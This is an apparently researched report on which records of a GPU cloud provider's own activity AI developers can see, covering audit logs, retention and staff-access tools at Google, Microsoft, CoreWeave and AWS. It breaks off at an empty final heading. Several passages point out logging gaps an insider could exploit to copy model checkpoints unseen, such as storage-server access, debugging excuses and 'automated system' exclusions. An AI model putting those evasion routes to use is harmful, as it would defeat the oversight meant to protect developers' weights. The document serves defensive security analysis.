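# What customers of GPU clouds can see of the provider's own activity

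## Who controls each layer of a rented GPU machine

A GPU cloud rents out servers with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which companies train and run most large AI models. The provider owns or operates the machines. The tenant, here usually an AI developer, connects over a network, loads its own software and data, and pays by the hour or under a multi-year contract. Some providers are hyperscalers, the very large general-purpose clouds such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle. Others are neoclouds, younger companies such as CoreWeave, Nebius, Crusoe and Lambda that mainly rent out GPUs.

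A developer that rents a GPU machine keeps its training code and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) on computers that the provider's staff and software can reach. A provider-side compromise is unauthorised access to that code or those weights that starts from the provider's staff, systems or hardware. Whether the developer would notice one depends on which records of the provider's activity it receives, and that depends first on who runs each part of the machine.

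OpenAI and Anthropic typically rent from data-centre operators and neoclouds, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Compute Race*, citing CNBC. OpenAI's contracts with CoreWeave were worth up to $22.4 billion by September 2025, and CoreWeave (2025) said the latest would power the training of OpenAI's next models. The Russian business magazine Инк lists Anthropic deals over eight months with Amazon, Google, SpaceX, the British provider Nscale, and Volta, a cloud start-up that was about seven months old when it won a six-year, $10 billion contract.

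The SpaceX deal is unusual because the provider also owns one of Anthropic's rivals, xAI, which develops the Grok models. Anthropic took the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre with over 220,000 GPUs, as Axios reported in *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). According to a SpaceX share prospectus quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), Anthropic also gets capacity at Colossus II, where xAI was training Grok 5.

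A GPU cloud provider may itself rent machines from another company. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) estimates that Microsoft was spending about $200 million a month at neoclouds in 2024. According to *Девять из десяти*, from the Russian trade site ServerNews, Microsoft's rentals from CoreWeave served OpenAI, so OpenAI depended on two providers. Resellers also rent out machines they rent from others, on a smaller scale. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) report in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* that they found "tenants of tenants" while testing one neocloud. Each extra company in the chain has its own staff and logs, and the developer may have no contract with that company under which to request the logs.

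### From the building to the training job

A rented GPU server often contains several computers, and the tenant runs only one of them.

The first layer is the building, including its power, cooling and locks. CoreWeave describes guarded sites with cameras at every access point and biometric entry for its employees. It also uses colocation providers, which rent out floor space and power for other companies' servers. The firm that controls entry to the building keeps the entry logs and camera footage, and the customer renting the GPUs has no part in producing them.

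Each server contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer for administering the machine remotely. According to Patel and Nishball, providers use the BMC's own network to reinstall operating systems and monitor temperatures, fan speeds and power draw. Because this access is powerful, careful providers keep tenants away from the BMC. CoreWeave blocks access to the BMC from a server's operating system, according to Nanos, Nishball and Patel in *CoreWeave*, a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Only very large customers get access, through a gateway that limits them to the BMCs of their own machines. For other tenants' machines, only the provider can read the BMC logs.

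Firmware is the software stored in the chips of the server and its cards. It runs before any operating system starts, so a tenant's own logging begins too late to record what happened at that stage. The provider normally installs it. According to Oracle's *Secure Compute*, Oracle wipes and reinstalls firmware every time it prepares a server for a tenant, for every type of rental. This is meant to remove anything harmful that a previous tenant left behind, but the new tenant has to trust Oracle that this worked unless it gets separate evidence, such as an attestation (a statement, signed by hardware, of which software or firmware it has measured).

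A data processing unit (DPU) looks like a network card but has its own processor cores, memory, Linux installation and management port. Providers use it to keep tenants' networks apart. CoreWeave puts one in every server of its Kubernetes service. The DPU boots the server over the network, routes and filters traffic, and exports logs and metrics, all independently of the operating system on the host (the physical server beneath the tenant's software). Traffic to the internet and to storage crosses this card, so the provider can log it there or copy whatever the tenant has not encrypted. Oracle uses a network card of its own design for a similar purpose. Not every neocloud has DPUs. Patel and Nishball advised new providers to leave them out to save money.

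The layer above the hardware may be a hypervisor, the software that divides a physical server into virtual machines. It controls the memory and devices of every virtual machine it runs. Unless the hardware encrypts that memory, a hypervisor administrator can read a running program's data without leaving a trace in the logs inside the virtual machine.

The next layer is the operating system, where whoever has root (full administrative rights) can record logins, running programs and network connections in detail. Large training runs also need orchestration software to place work on hundreds or thousands of servers. The two usual choices are Kubernetes, which starts and restarts containers (programs packaged with everything they need), and Slurm, a job queue from scientific computing. Requests to a Kubernetes cluster go through one component, the API server, so that is the natural place to log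 who requested what.

Datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model in training) are usually stored on separate servers and disks, called the storage backend, which the provider runs. For example, Crusoe operates the shared file storage for its managed clusters on a backend from the company VAST Data, according to Crusoe's *Shared Responsibility Model*. A tenant can log each read and write that its own programs make, but not a provider engineer's reads of the same disks from the provider's side.

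The training job is the top layer, and the tenant controls it in every form of rental. The tenant chooses what the job logs and can store those logs on systems the provider does not run.

### Three forms of rental

How much of the stack the tenant can watch depends on what it rents.

When a customer rents a virtual machine from a hyperscaler, the provider controls the hypervisor and everything below it. According to AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS operates everything from the host operating system and the virtualisation layer down to the building, while the customer manages the guest operating system (the one inside the virtual machine) and its applications. The customer can log the guest thoroughly, but the disks and network cards the guest reports are virtual. Oracle also sells virtual machines on a server reserved for one customer, according to its *Cloud Compute FAQ*. This keeps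 other customers off the server, but Oracle still controls the hypervisor.

In a managed Kubernetes or Slurm cluster, the provider also controls higher layers of the software. CoreWeave supplies each server's operating-system image and the GPU and network drivers, and it runs the API server, the scheduler and the database that holds the cluster's state. The tenant decides when to install a published image and which driver version to use, but CoreWeave moves tenants off versions that have reached end of life. Crusoe divides control in much the same way. The tenant can still install its own monitoring tools on the servers, and CoreWeave names some, but they run on an operating system that the provider built, alongside the provider's own endpoint-protection agent from the security firm CrowdStrike. Nanos and colleagues heard complaints from CoreWeave users that its security restrictions block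 many profiling tools by default.

A dedicated bare-metal cluster gives the tenant whole physical servers with no provider hypervisor under the tenant's operating system. Oracle says that its bare-metal machines have no Oracle software on them and run only what the customer chooses. The tenant can log everything from the operating system upward, install its own scheduler, and decide whether provider staff get accounts. Nanos and colleagues report that frontier labs tend to choose this form and to limit the operator to read-only access. The provider still controls the firmware, the BMC, the DPU, the network switches and usually the storage backend.

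The table shows who administers each layer in a typical contract of each form.

| Layer | Virtual machine at a hyperscaler | Managed Kubernetes or Slurm cluster | Dedicated bare-metal cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and power | Provider or its landlord | Provider or its landlord | Provider or its landlord |
| BMC and firmware | Provider | Provider | Provider, with limited BMC access for some very large tenants |
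| DPU, where there is one | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Hypervisor | Provider | Provider, where there is one | None |
| Operating system | Tenant | Provider builds it, tenant times the updates | Tenant |
| Orchestration | Tenant, unless it rents this as a service | Provider | Tenant |
| Storage backend | Provider | Provider | Usually provider |
| Training job | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant |
| Where the tenant's own logging starts | Guest operating system | Containers, and the server's operating system within limits | Operating system on the physical server |

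"Bare metal" means that no hypervisor runs beneath the operating system, but the provider may still supply the operating system itself. CoreWeave's managed clusters run on bare metal, for example, with an operating system and a monitoring agent that CoreWeave supplies. A developer that wants to know who can act on its machines has to ask separately who built the operating system image and who has root access.

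Bare metal also gives providers a reason to restrict what tenants can see. A tenant with root on a physical server is closer to the BMC and the DPU, and could use them to attack the provider or the next tenant. Nanos and colleagues therefore consider it bad design to give any tenant access to the BMC network or to a DPU's management port. As a result, cautious providers often close off the components whose logs a security-conscious developer would most want.

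### Why shared responsibility also divides the logs

Providers set out this division in a shared responsibility model, which states which party must secure each layer. AWS describes its own part as security "of" the cloud and the customer's as security "in" the cloud. For rented infrastructure, Google Cloud leaves most of the security work to the customer and handles the underlying infrastructure and physical security. NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model*, written for its partner clouds, makes the operator responsible for everything up to and including orchestration and the tenant responsible for the applications it runs in containers. It also assigns duties to the end users of those applications.

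These documents list duties rather than who can access what. CoreWeave makes customers wholly responsible for the data in their storage, and says on the same page that it accesses customer data only as needed for critical operations. Both can be true, because customers have to organise, protect and clean up their files, but the provider may still be able to open any that aren't encrypted with keys it cannot use.

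Whoever runs a layer also controls its logs, because each layer's software produces that layer's log. The administrator of a hypervisor or a storage server decides what it records, how long the records are kept and who may read them. CoreWeave lists endpoint detection and response (software that watches computers for signs of intrusion) and the monitoring of its network perimeter among its own tasks, and leaves access policy and data protection to the customer. Crusoe collects telemetry from hosts, GPUs and the network between them, while its customers monitor their own applications and gather their own logs.

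AWS says that verification of security controls is also shared, and that customers can use its compliance documents to evaluate the controls it operates. The US National Security Agency's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024) says that customers usually cannot do any security testing of the underlying infrastructure and should consider third-party assessments. It also tells customers to hunt for intruders themselves, because providers are not responsible for detecting an intrusion that follows from a customer's mistake. This advice is reasonable for the layers a tenant runs, but it does not help much below them, where a tenant can search only the records that the provider hands over.

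### Three kinds of record

Cloud engineers distinguish the control plane, the interfaces through which someone creates, changes and deletes resources, from the data plane, the path on which programs read, write and compute on data. An account audit log mainly covers the control plane, because it records actions taken on a tenant's resources through the provider's interfaces. NSA's *Manage Cloud Logs for Effective Threat Hunting* (2024) lists the provisioning of resources and changes to service configurations among the events in such logs. If a developer's employee deletes a server or makes a storage bucket public, the developer should find a record of it in the audit log.

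A staff-access record shows the tenant when one of the provider's employees has entered the tenant's systems or opened its data. NSA observes that many providers commit to entering customer resources only in specific circumstances, typically to answer a support request, and often with the customer's consent or with notice. Such a commitment does not by itself produce a record. Nanos and colleagues report that CoreWeave routes its engineers' privileged logins through an access-control product called Teleport, with customer approvals and keystroke-level logs. Those logs count as a staff-access record only once the tenant receives them.

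Everything else the provider collects to protect itself is internal security telemetry: alerts from endpoint agents, BMC and DPU logs, hypervisor events, logins to storage servers, and door entries. This telemetry would probably contain the best evidence of a provider-side compromise, but it is also what tenants are least likely to see, partly because on shared systems it contains traces of other customers.

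Suppose an engineer at the provider logs in to a storage server to replace a failing disk and copies a tenant's checkpoint. The engineer made no request through the tenant's account, so the account audit log may well contain nothing about it. A staff-access record would show the login if the provider keeps one for storage servers and shares it. The provider's internal telemetry probably includes the login and perhaps the copying, but someone at the provider would have to check it.

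That engineer's visit combines two of the four provider-side compromises that matter most for a developer. The first is misuse of a staff account, in which an employee, or an outsider with an employee's credentials, uses the provider's ordinary administrative tools to reach a tenant's machines or data. The second is altered host software, meaning a hypervisor, operating-system image or provider agent that somebody has changed so that it reads or passes on what the tenant's programs handle. The third is altered firmware in the BMC, the DPU or the server's other chips, which can act similarly from beneath the operating system and survive a complete reinstallation of the host. The fourth is a copy taken from the storage backend, where the intruder reads the weights or data directly from the provider's disks without accessing the tenant's servers.

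## What account audit logs record and leave out

Crusoe, Nebius, CoreWeave, AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft all give tenants an account audit log, so a developer would probably look there first for signs of such an intrusion. An entry usually starts with a request to the provider's API (application programming interface). When an employee clicks a button in the provider's web console, types a command or runs an automation tool, this sends a request to the control plane, which carries it out and writes an entry.

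Crusoe's *Audit Logs* includes a sample entry for a user who starts a virtual machine called my-vm. The user clicks a button in the console, which sends the request to Crusoe's control plane with proof of the user's identity. The control plane checks that the user is allowed to start the machine, then starts it. The entry records a start time of 23:10:11 and an end time of 23:10:29.

The actor fields in the entry give the user's ID, email address and type, which here is "User". The target fields give the machine's ID, name and type. The client address is the network address the request came from, and the "surface" field gives the interface, here the console. The result is "OK", and the error message field is empty. Other fields name the customer's organisation, the project and the location.

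The sample log entry gives the location of my-vm only as a zone, us-east1-a, and doesn't identify the physical server on which it started. A tenant can see from the entry who requested the machine and whether the request succeeded, but not what firmware and hypervisor the server was running.

Nebius's audit logs record more of the steps in handling a request. Each entry has separate fields for whether the user proved their identity, whether they had permission, the request, the response and the status of the operation. When someone changes or deletes a resource, the entry can also include the resource's earlier state, so the tenant can see which settings changed. Each entry also has a trace ID that links the calls the request set off between Nebius's own systems, but the tenant would need Nebius's internal records to follow the trace.

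Entries can arrive late or out of order. Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor* gives a usual delay of 3 to 20 minutes. Log files from CloudTrail, AWS's audit log service, list events in no particular order, according to AWS's *CloudTrail concepts*. If an event arrives late or with missing information, AWS can add a note explaining why. One listed reason is an outage that stopped a service from logging, which AWS calls exceptionally rare.

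### Reads and activity inside a machine

All six logs cover changes made through the control plane, such as creating a server or giving someone a new role. They differ more on requests that only read information. Crusoe leaves out all requests to view or list something, and the Azure activity log doesn't typically include reads either. According to its *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, Google Cloud records reads of a resource's configuration in a separate Data Access log, which is off by default for every service except the analytics database BigQuery. CloudTrail records read-only management requests, and one of Nebius's sample events is a request to list service accounts (accounts for software rather than people).

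This difference matters when somebody steals an employee's credentials. An intruder often begins by listing what the account contains. Crusoe's audit log would record the login and then nothing until the intruder changed something.

Every provider that offers logging of data-plane events, such as a program reading a checkpoint from storage, requires customers to turn on a separate setting or ask support for it. By default, Nebius records up to 1,000 of these events per second in each region and drops the rest, according to its *Quotas in Audit Logs*.

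Account audit logs also record little about activity inside a running machine. Crusoe gives the example of logins over SSH, the usual way to log in to a remote server. Its log leaves them out, so the tenant has to record them in the operating system. Nebius's log does cover its serial console, a text connection to a virtual machine that works even when the machine's network does not. That makes the console a useful way in for both repair engineers and intruders.

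### Retention and copies on the tenant's own systems

Crusoe keeps audit log entries for 90 days. The Azure activity log covers the same period, and AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* also gives 90 days for CloudTrail's free event history. CoreWeave's *Service levels and limits* lists three months for audit logs and seven days for other logs, including platform logs. CoreWeave describes these limits as best-effort guidelines and aims to retain 99.999% of audit logs for the full three months.

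Google Cloud's retention periods are harder to confirm. In 2019 Google Cloud listed 400 days for logs of administrative changes and system events, and 30 days for logs of data access. The website Inventive HQ also gives 400 days for system events, but Google's overview refers readers to a separate page of limits for the number. Nebius's instructions for viewing and exporting events don't give a retention period.

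A developer that might discover an intrusion after more than three months therefore needs its own copy of the logs. AWS customers can create a trail, which delivers events to a storage bucket for as long as the trail exists. Google Cloud customers can create "sinks", rules that route entries to other storage, including destinations outside Google's logging service. Azure customers can route entries with a diagnostic setting and keep them for up to 12 years in Microsoft's log analysis service.

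CoreWeave's equivalent is Telemetry Relay, a service that forwards logs to systems outside CoreWeave's own monitoring platform. The customer connects a log stream to a destination with a "pipeline". In June 2026 CoreWeave announced that customers could set this up themselves for HTTPS destinations (secure web addresses), once support had enabled it for their organisation. By late July CoreWeave had added AWS storage buckets as destinations. Customers can forward four streams: console audit logs, CoreWeave API audit logs, Kubernetes API audit logs and Kubernetes events.

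Platform logs are not among those four, so a customer that wants them forwarded has to ask CoreWeave's support team, which will assess whether that is feasible and how long it would take. The forwarded copy can also be less complete than the original, because CoreWeave accepts log lines of up to 256 KB in its own store but only 100 KB through Telemetry Relay, and may shorten or drop longer ones.

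Nebius offers one-off exports instead of a continuous feed. The tenant chooses a time range, and Nebius writes the events to a storage bucket in the same region for the tenant to download. Since 13 August 2026 Nebius has stored new events only in the region where they occurred, so a tenant with machines in several regions has to search and export each region's events separately.

Nebius' audit log service is still in preview, according to *Audit Logs*. When Nebius launched the preview, it recommended the service for test environments and non-critical production work. The terms that Nebius (2025) published for the service include no guaranteed service level.

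Crusoe describes no export feature, but it publishes a short program that fetches log entries through its API. A tenant could run it daily and save the results. A copy on the tenant's own systems survives if someone later deletes or alters the provider's version, but it contains only what the provider's software recorded.

In the table below, "not described" means that the provider's audit log documentation does not cover the point. The provider may still keep such a record.

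| Log | Control-plane events | Data-plane events | Actions the provider starts | Defaults | Retention | Export to the tenant's own store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crusoe | Changes, logins and billing actions, but no reads | None | Not described | No set-up needed, for admins only | 90 days | Through the API; no export feature described |
| Nebius | Changes and at least some reads | Object storage, in preview | Some, under the name "Nebius" | Control plane on, data plane off | Not described | One-off export to a bucket in the same region |
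| CoreWeave | Console, CoreWeave API and Kubernetes API | Object storage, in limited availability | Staff support access, if the customer enables that feature | Object storage logs off; others not described | 3 months for audit logs, 7 days for other logs | Continuous, through Telemetry Relay |
| AWS CloudTrail | Changes and reads | Available for many services | Service events, marked "AWS Internal" | Management events on, data events off | 90 days in event history | Continuous, through a trail |
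| Google Cloud audit logs | Changes; reads in the Data Access log | Data Access log | System Event log | Changes and system events always on; data access mostly off | 400 days, or 30 for data access (2019 figures) | Continuous, through sinks |
| Microsoft Azure activity log | Changes, but typically no reads | Separate resource logs | Maintenance notices and health events | Activity log on, resource logs off | 90 days | Continuous, through a diagnostic setting |

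### Why work beneath the API may leave no entry

The entry for my-vm exists because a request passed through Crusoe's control plane. The engineer in the earlier example copied a checkpoint from a storage server without making such a request. A colleague could also pause a virtual machine with the hypervisor's own tools, or use the BMC to restart a server and boot it from a different disk, without making one. The account audit log may not record any of these actions.

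An empty account audit log is weak evidence that nobody touched the host, because the log looks the same to the tenant if somebody did so from beneath the tenant's environment. This is an inference from how the logs work, and it applies only to the account audit log, not to the provider's internal telemetry.

Provider staff may also use the ordinary API, and the audit log may then include an entry for the request. Crusoe does not explain on its audit log page how it treats such requests. The actor in its sample has the type "User", which suggests that other types exist, but Crusoe does not list them there. If a Crusoe support engineer restarted a customer's machine through the API, the log might show the engineer under one of these types or might not record the restart.

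Tenants can see somewhat more on a managed Kubernetes cluster. If a provider engineer uses Kubernetes commands to open a shell in a tenant's container, the API server's audit log should record it. CoreWeave has dashboards for these audit logs and for the general logs of the API server, the scheduler and other parts of the control plane. But an engineer with root access to the underlying server can read the container's files and memory without going through the API server, which CoreWeave also runs.

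AWS calls its event history immutable, and Microsoft says customers can't change or delete activity log entries. This helps stop an intruder who has taken over a customer's account from hiding the traces. Neither company says on these pages whether its own administrators can change or delete entries.

### Maintenance, migration and host replacement

Some of the provider's activity appears in the account log, usually because it interrupts the customer's machine. The clearest case is Google Cloud's System Event log, which Google's systems write to when they change a customer's resources without a direct request from a user. Customers can't turn this log off.

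Maintenance on Google Cloud is easier to notice on GPU machines than on most others. Before maintenance on a host, Google can move most virtual machines to another host while they keep running. This is called live migration and is logged as "migrateOnHostMaintenance". Google Cloud does not support live migration for machines with GPUs or for bare metal. It sends these a shutdown signal, waits 60 seconds, forces them off if necessary, and logs "terminateOnHostMaintenance". This would stop a training job, so the developer would notice even without the log.

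Google Cloud's *Troubleshooting VM shutdowns and reboots* lists the log entries to look for when a virtual machine shuts down or reboots. They include "hostError" for a crash caused by faulty hardware or software on Google's side, and "automaticRestart" for the restart that may follow, on the same server or another in the same zone. The log gives the actor for system events as system@google.com, which doesn't identify any particular employee or program.

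These entries show that Google interrupted the machine, but they give little detail about the work. For urgent repairs, Google puts a failure category in the machine's metadata. The documentation describes no field for changes made to the host while the machine was off. If Google's systems delete a machine shortly after stopping it for maintenance, the customer sees the deletion but may not see the maintenance event that led to it.

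Google also makes some small hypervisor and network upgrades while the customer's machine keeps running on the same host. Google's description of host maintenance does not mention a log entry for these upgrades. This gap matters to a developer worried about altered host software, because an intruder who could install a malicious change the same way would not have to stop the machine.

Azure's activity log includes notices of planned maintenance, according to Microsoft's *Use the Azure portal to view service health notifications*. The log also has health events for individual machines, which separate problems the user caused from those the platform caused. In one sample event from Microsoft's *Azure Activity Log event schema*, a virtual machine becomes unavailable. The stated cause is "PlatformInitiated", and the only explanation is that the machine "has experienced an unexpected event". Azure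 does not record a health event if a machine recovers in under 35 seconds.

AWS sends its maintenance notices through AWS Health, a service separate from CloudTrail, so a developer that saves only its CloudTrail events will not have them. The developer needs both to check whether a reboot was expected. AWS's *Reference* for the format of these notices says that notices of scheduled maintenance generally go out about two weeks in advance.

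The neoclouds' documentation has less about this. Crusoe does not mention maintenance or host replacement in its description of the audit log, and CoreWeave does not list them as a separate stream in Telemetry Relay. CoreWeave's stream of Kubernetes events may partly make up for this, because Kubernetes normally generates an event when a server stops responding, whatever the cause. The tenant can see from such an event that a server disappeared from the cluster, but usually not why.

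### Entries under the provider's own name

The other exception arises when the provider's software or staff act through the same control plane as the customer. AWS's *Non-API events captured by CloudTrail* describes a category of logged events that an AWS service creates without a request to the public API. In one example from AWS's *Amazon Web Services service events*, AWS automatically replaces a customer's encryption key, and the log names "AWS Internal" as the source. An entry like this shows that the action came from AWS but doesn't name a person.

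Google Cloud similarly replaces the caller's network address with "private" when one of its services calls another over its internal production network. It does this even if a customer's request set off the call, so "private" alone does not show that Google acted on its own initiative. In logs of requests that a security policy blocked, Google also replaces some employees' email addresses with "google-internal".

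Nebius has the most direct marker of the six. If the actor in an entry is a service account called "Nebius", Nebius triggered the event during maintenance or a support investigation. The entry shows only that name, without the ID that other service accounts have. The missing ID should help a tenant recognise an imitation, since an intruder who created a service account called "Nebius" in the tenant's own organisation would presumably leave an ID in the log.

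A developer that uses Nebius could set an alert for that name and compare each event with its support tickets and maintenance notices. It would have good reason to question any event that matched neither. The entry does not record which employee was involved or whether the reason was maintenance or support, and it appears only if the work went through Nebius's control plane. The audit logs that CoreWeave forwards can include more specific records of access by its support staff, but only for customers that have enabled a feature called Support Access Management.

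## Records of access by the provider's staff

Google Cloud, Microsoft, CoreWeave and AWS each describe a way for customers to learn about access by the provider's employees. Google writes a log entry when an employee opens customer content. Microsoft asks the customer for permission beforehand. CoreWeave does both for customers that request it, and AWS shows certain staff actions in the audit logs of EKS, its managed Kubernetes service.

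### Google Access Transparency and Access Approval

Suppose a developer can't open a checkpoint in Google's Cloud Storage and files a support case. As Google Cloud (2020) described the process, an employee who wants to look at customer data has to be on the right access list and sign in from a trusted device with a physical security key. A tool then checks the employee's role and the stated reason, such as the case number. Some tools also require a colleague to authorise the access.

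If the customer has switched on Access Approval, the employee also needs the customer's consent. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval*, Google notifies the customer by email or through a message that the customer's software can read, and one of the customer's administrators approves or denies the request. Google signs each request cryptographically so that the customer can check that nobody has altered it, and the customer can supply the signing key. The customer can also revoke an active approval at any time.

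When the employee opens the file, Google's systems write an entry in the Access Transparency log. Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs* includes a sample entry for access to an object called foo123 in a storage bucket. The entry gives the action as "GoogleInternal.Read", along with the support case number and the ID of the customer's approval. It also gives the employee's job family ("Engineering"), employer (Google LLC), desk location (the United States) and location at the time of access (Canada), but not the employee's name. Google's logging pipeline received the sample entry about 13 seconds after its timestamp. Google Cloud's product page, *Access Transparency*, promises delivery in "near real time" without giving a figure.

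The "employee" may also be software, since Google now uses AI support agents. These appear under the job title "Support Agent", with question marks in place of a country.

An entry may not show how much data a staff member saw. The permission type "DATA_READ", for example, means that the person had permission to read customer data, but Google warns that it does not confirm that they did. Google describes no field for the amount of data read or for copies made. A developer that found an unexpected entry for a checkpoint would have to ask Google whether the file had left Google's systems.

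If the entry gives a support case as the reason for the access, the customer can look up the case among its own tickets. Google employees may also open customer data for debugging that no customer asked for, and Google does not share its internal ticket numbers for that work. The customer then has nothing to compare the stated reason with, which makes debugging a good choice for an insider who needs a false excuse.

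Google now turns Access Transparency on by default for every organisation. The product page has listed a paid support plan as a requirement, so a customer with an older account has some reason to check that it is on. Google Cloud's *Enabling Access Transparency* explains where in the console to do this. Access Approval stays off until the customer enables it.

Google Cloud's Access Transparency log covers most of what a developer would use for training. Google Cloud's *Supported services* lists Compute Engine, which rents out virtual machines with GPUs, along with Google's managed Kubernetes service and its TPUs (AI chips of its own design). For storage, it lists Cloud Storage, virtual disks and two shared file systems, Filestore and Managed Lustre. According to Google Cloud's *Access Transparency release notes*, support became generally available for TPUs in September 2025 and for Managed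 Lustre in February 2026. Google Cloud also offers Access Approval for all of these compute and storage services. Google says it does not always log staff access to customer data on its managed AI platform, Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* sets out five situations in which an employee's access, or an access by Google's software, produces no entry:

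- The law forbids Google to tell the customer.
- The customer gave the employee access through its own permission settings. Those actions go into the ordinary audit logs, if the customer has enabled them.
- The access does not target customer data, as when an employee calculates the average record size across many customers' databases.
- The employee sees only a name or public identifier, such as that of a project, bucket or virtual machine.
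- The access comes from Google's standard automated systems and code.

The exclusion for automated systems matters most when the provider itself is compromised. It makes sense in ordinary use because a storage service reads its customers' files constantly, and a log of every read would be useless. Google also checks that several people reviewed the automated systems' code before it entered production. But an intruder who got a malicious change through that review, or bypassed it, could read a checkpoint with code that Google's systems treated as standard. In 2020 Google described separate "deployment integrity logs", which its security team monitors for unreviewed code in privileged environments but which customers cannot see.

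Google still promises broader coverage than an account audit log provides. When Google Cloud made Access Transparency generally available in 2018, it said the logs covered manual, targeted access at every layer of the stack, not only access through public interfaces. By that description, the log should show when an engineer deliberately opens one customer's files on a storage server, even if the engineer makes no request through the customer's account.

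### Azure Customer Lockbox

Microsoft's Customer Lockbox begins in a similar way. In Microsoft's typical example, a customer opens a support ticket and a Microsoft engineer tries to solve the problem with standard tools and the data the service generates about itself. If that fails, the engineer requests temporary extra permissions through an internal system. The system checks the scope of the resource, the permissions requested and how the engineer signed in, and it may also require a manager's approval.

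If the work requires direct access to customer data, Microsoft emails the customer's designated approvers. Microsoft used to cite remote desktop access to a customer's virtual machine as an example of such access. An approver can open the original support ticket, then accept or refuse the request. If the approver accepts, the engineer gets access for the period stated in the request. If no one answers within four days, the request expires and the engineer gets no access.

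Lockbox logs requests about particular resources in the Azure activity log, recording that someone created, approved or denied a request, or that it expired. Microsoft describes no record in Lockbox of the files the engineer opened or the commands they ran. Miller (2026), in *Azure Lockbox Helps Customers Control Data Access by Microsoft*, says that the feature helps ensure a complete audit trail for access. That seems too generous if "complete" includes what happened after the approval.

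Lockbox is free, but a global administrator has to enable it for the whole organisation, and the customer needs an Azure support plan of at least the Developer level. Miller notes that the support plan requirement could shut out companies that buy their Azure support from a third party. Approvers must also hold the right role before a request starts, so at companies that give administrators their powers only for short periods, an administrator who activates the role later cannot approve that request.

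Microsoft supports Lockbox for services including virtual machines, its managed Kubernetes service, Azure Storage and Elastic SAN (a block storage service). Its list of supported services does not include Azure Machine Learning, the company's managed training platform, or Azure Managed Lustre, a file system for large computing jobs. A developer could therefore have Lockbox for its GPU machines but not for the file system that supplies their data.

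Microsoft also lets its staff bypass Lockbox in several situations, including emergencies outside standard procedures, such as a major outage. An earlier version of the documentation limited this exception to restoring services and preventing the loss or corruption of data, but Microsoft later added investigating a security or abuse incident. If Microsoft suspected an intruder in its systems, its investigators could therefore look at a customer's data without a Lockbox request, and the customer would have to hear about it some other way.

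Customer Lockbox also excludes incidental exposure. Microsoft's example is a network engineer who captures traffic on a network device to find a fault and happens to collect customer data. Microsoft says that such work rarely exposes a meaningful amount of data and suggests encryption with customer-managed keys as further protection. But a malicious engineer could capture traffic in the same way on purpose, and the customer would not receive a Lockbox request unless Microsoft's internal systems detected that purpose. Legal demands for data do not trigger a request either.

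### CoreWeave Support Access Management

CoreWeave's system gives a tenant more detail about what an engineer did, but for a narrower set of machines. CoreWeave said in an April 2026 release note that its employees have no standing access to customer environments and must request temporary access each time. With Support Access Management, the customer decides whether to approve those requests. It is off until the customer asks CoreWeave's support team to enable it.

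CoreWeave's *Support access management* describes how its employees request access. An employee with a company device connects through CoreWeave's corporate network to Teleport, its access-control product, and requests access to a particular system, giving a reason and the permissions needed. According to the version updated in July 2026, CoreWeave then emails the people in the customer's organisation who have the "Access Request Approver" role. According to an earlier version, it used a shared Slack channel by default.

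The approver has two hours to respond. If the approver accepts, access lasts eight hours by default, after which CoreWeave revokes it and ends the session. If nobody responds, the request expires, and CoreWeave may send another or try to solve the problem without access.

An employee can request one of two roles on a Kubernetes cluster. The "viewers" role can read most resources but not Secrets, the Kubernetes objects that hold passwords and keys. The "super-admins" role has full access. An approver can turn down a request for "super-admins" if "viewers" seems enough to deal with the fault.

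Employees log in to the physical servers beneath the cluster over SSH, typically as a user called "acc" with sudo rights, which normally allow a user to run commands as root. Approval of this access is a serious matter for a developer because an engineer with root on a training server can usually read files, inspect the memory of running programs and turn off local monitoring. The developer has to rely on the session records to learn whether the engineer did only what the access request described.

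CoreWeave offers three such records. Teleport's audit logs cover the requests, approvals and denials. CoreWeave can forward these logs and the Kubernetes audit logs in real time, but it does not commit to keeping either for later delivery, so a customer that wants a lasting history needs to set up forwarding from the start. The session log is the most revealing record because it lists the commands that the employee ran. CoreWeave supplies it within 24 hours of a customer's request, and it stays available for 12 months after the session began.

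CoreWeave also says its staff never impersonate individuals in the customer's organisation. A CoreWeave engineer's requests should therefore appear in the customer's Kubernetes logs under a CoreWeave identity. The customer could search for them and set an alert for any that fall outside an approved period.

However, the documented scope covers only CoreWeave's Kubernetes clusters and the physical servers underneath them. It does not mention BMCs, DPUs or storage backends. CoreWeave may well control and log staff access to those systems internally, but it does not promise customers an approval request or a session log for them. The listed scope would not cover an engineer who copied a checkpoint from a storage server or used a BMC to boot a GPU server from another disk.

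CoreWeave's service guarantees do not count time spent waiting for the customer's approval as downtime, so they do not cover delays caused by a slow answer. If part of the approval system fails and CoreWeave needs immediate access, the company asks for written approval by Slack or email. A developer should keep those messages with its other access records, since the Teleport logs may not contain the approval.

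### AWS staff actions on EKS clusters

AWS limits the tools its employees can use and does not describe a customer approval step. *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service gets independent affirmation of its zero operator access* says that AWS staff cannot log in interactively to the machines that run a customer's Kubernetes control plane. To investigate a problem, an employee signs in to a restricted administrative interface and chooses from a list of permitted actions. AWS says that none of these actions gives access to customer content and that several people must review any change to the interface.

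Some of these actions send a request to the cluster's API server, and that request appears in the cluster's audit log. Customers can see it only if they have enabled audit logging for that cluster. AWS also logs every use of the administrative interface, but describes those logs as part of its internal controls and does not say that customers receive them.

AWS hired the security consultancy NCC Group to review the design. AWS reports that the firm found no architectural gaps that would directly compromise AWS's claims, including the claim that staff actions on the API server are visible to customers. This is useful outside support, but an architecture review assesses how a system is supposed to work, so customers cannot use it to check whether anyone has bypassed the design.

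The EKS claims are mainly about the control plane. A developer's GPU servers are worker nodes, and for those AWS separately claims that its Nitro virtualisation system gives operators no access. The EKS audit log also does not cover reads from storage services. A developer that saw no AWS employee in its EKS log would therefore know little about access to its checkpoints, apart from what AWS says its design prevents.

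### What Oracle, Nebius, Crusoe and Lambda offer

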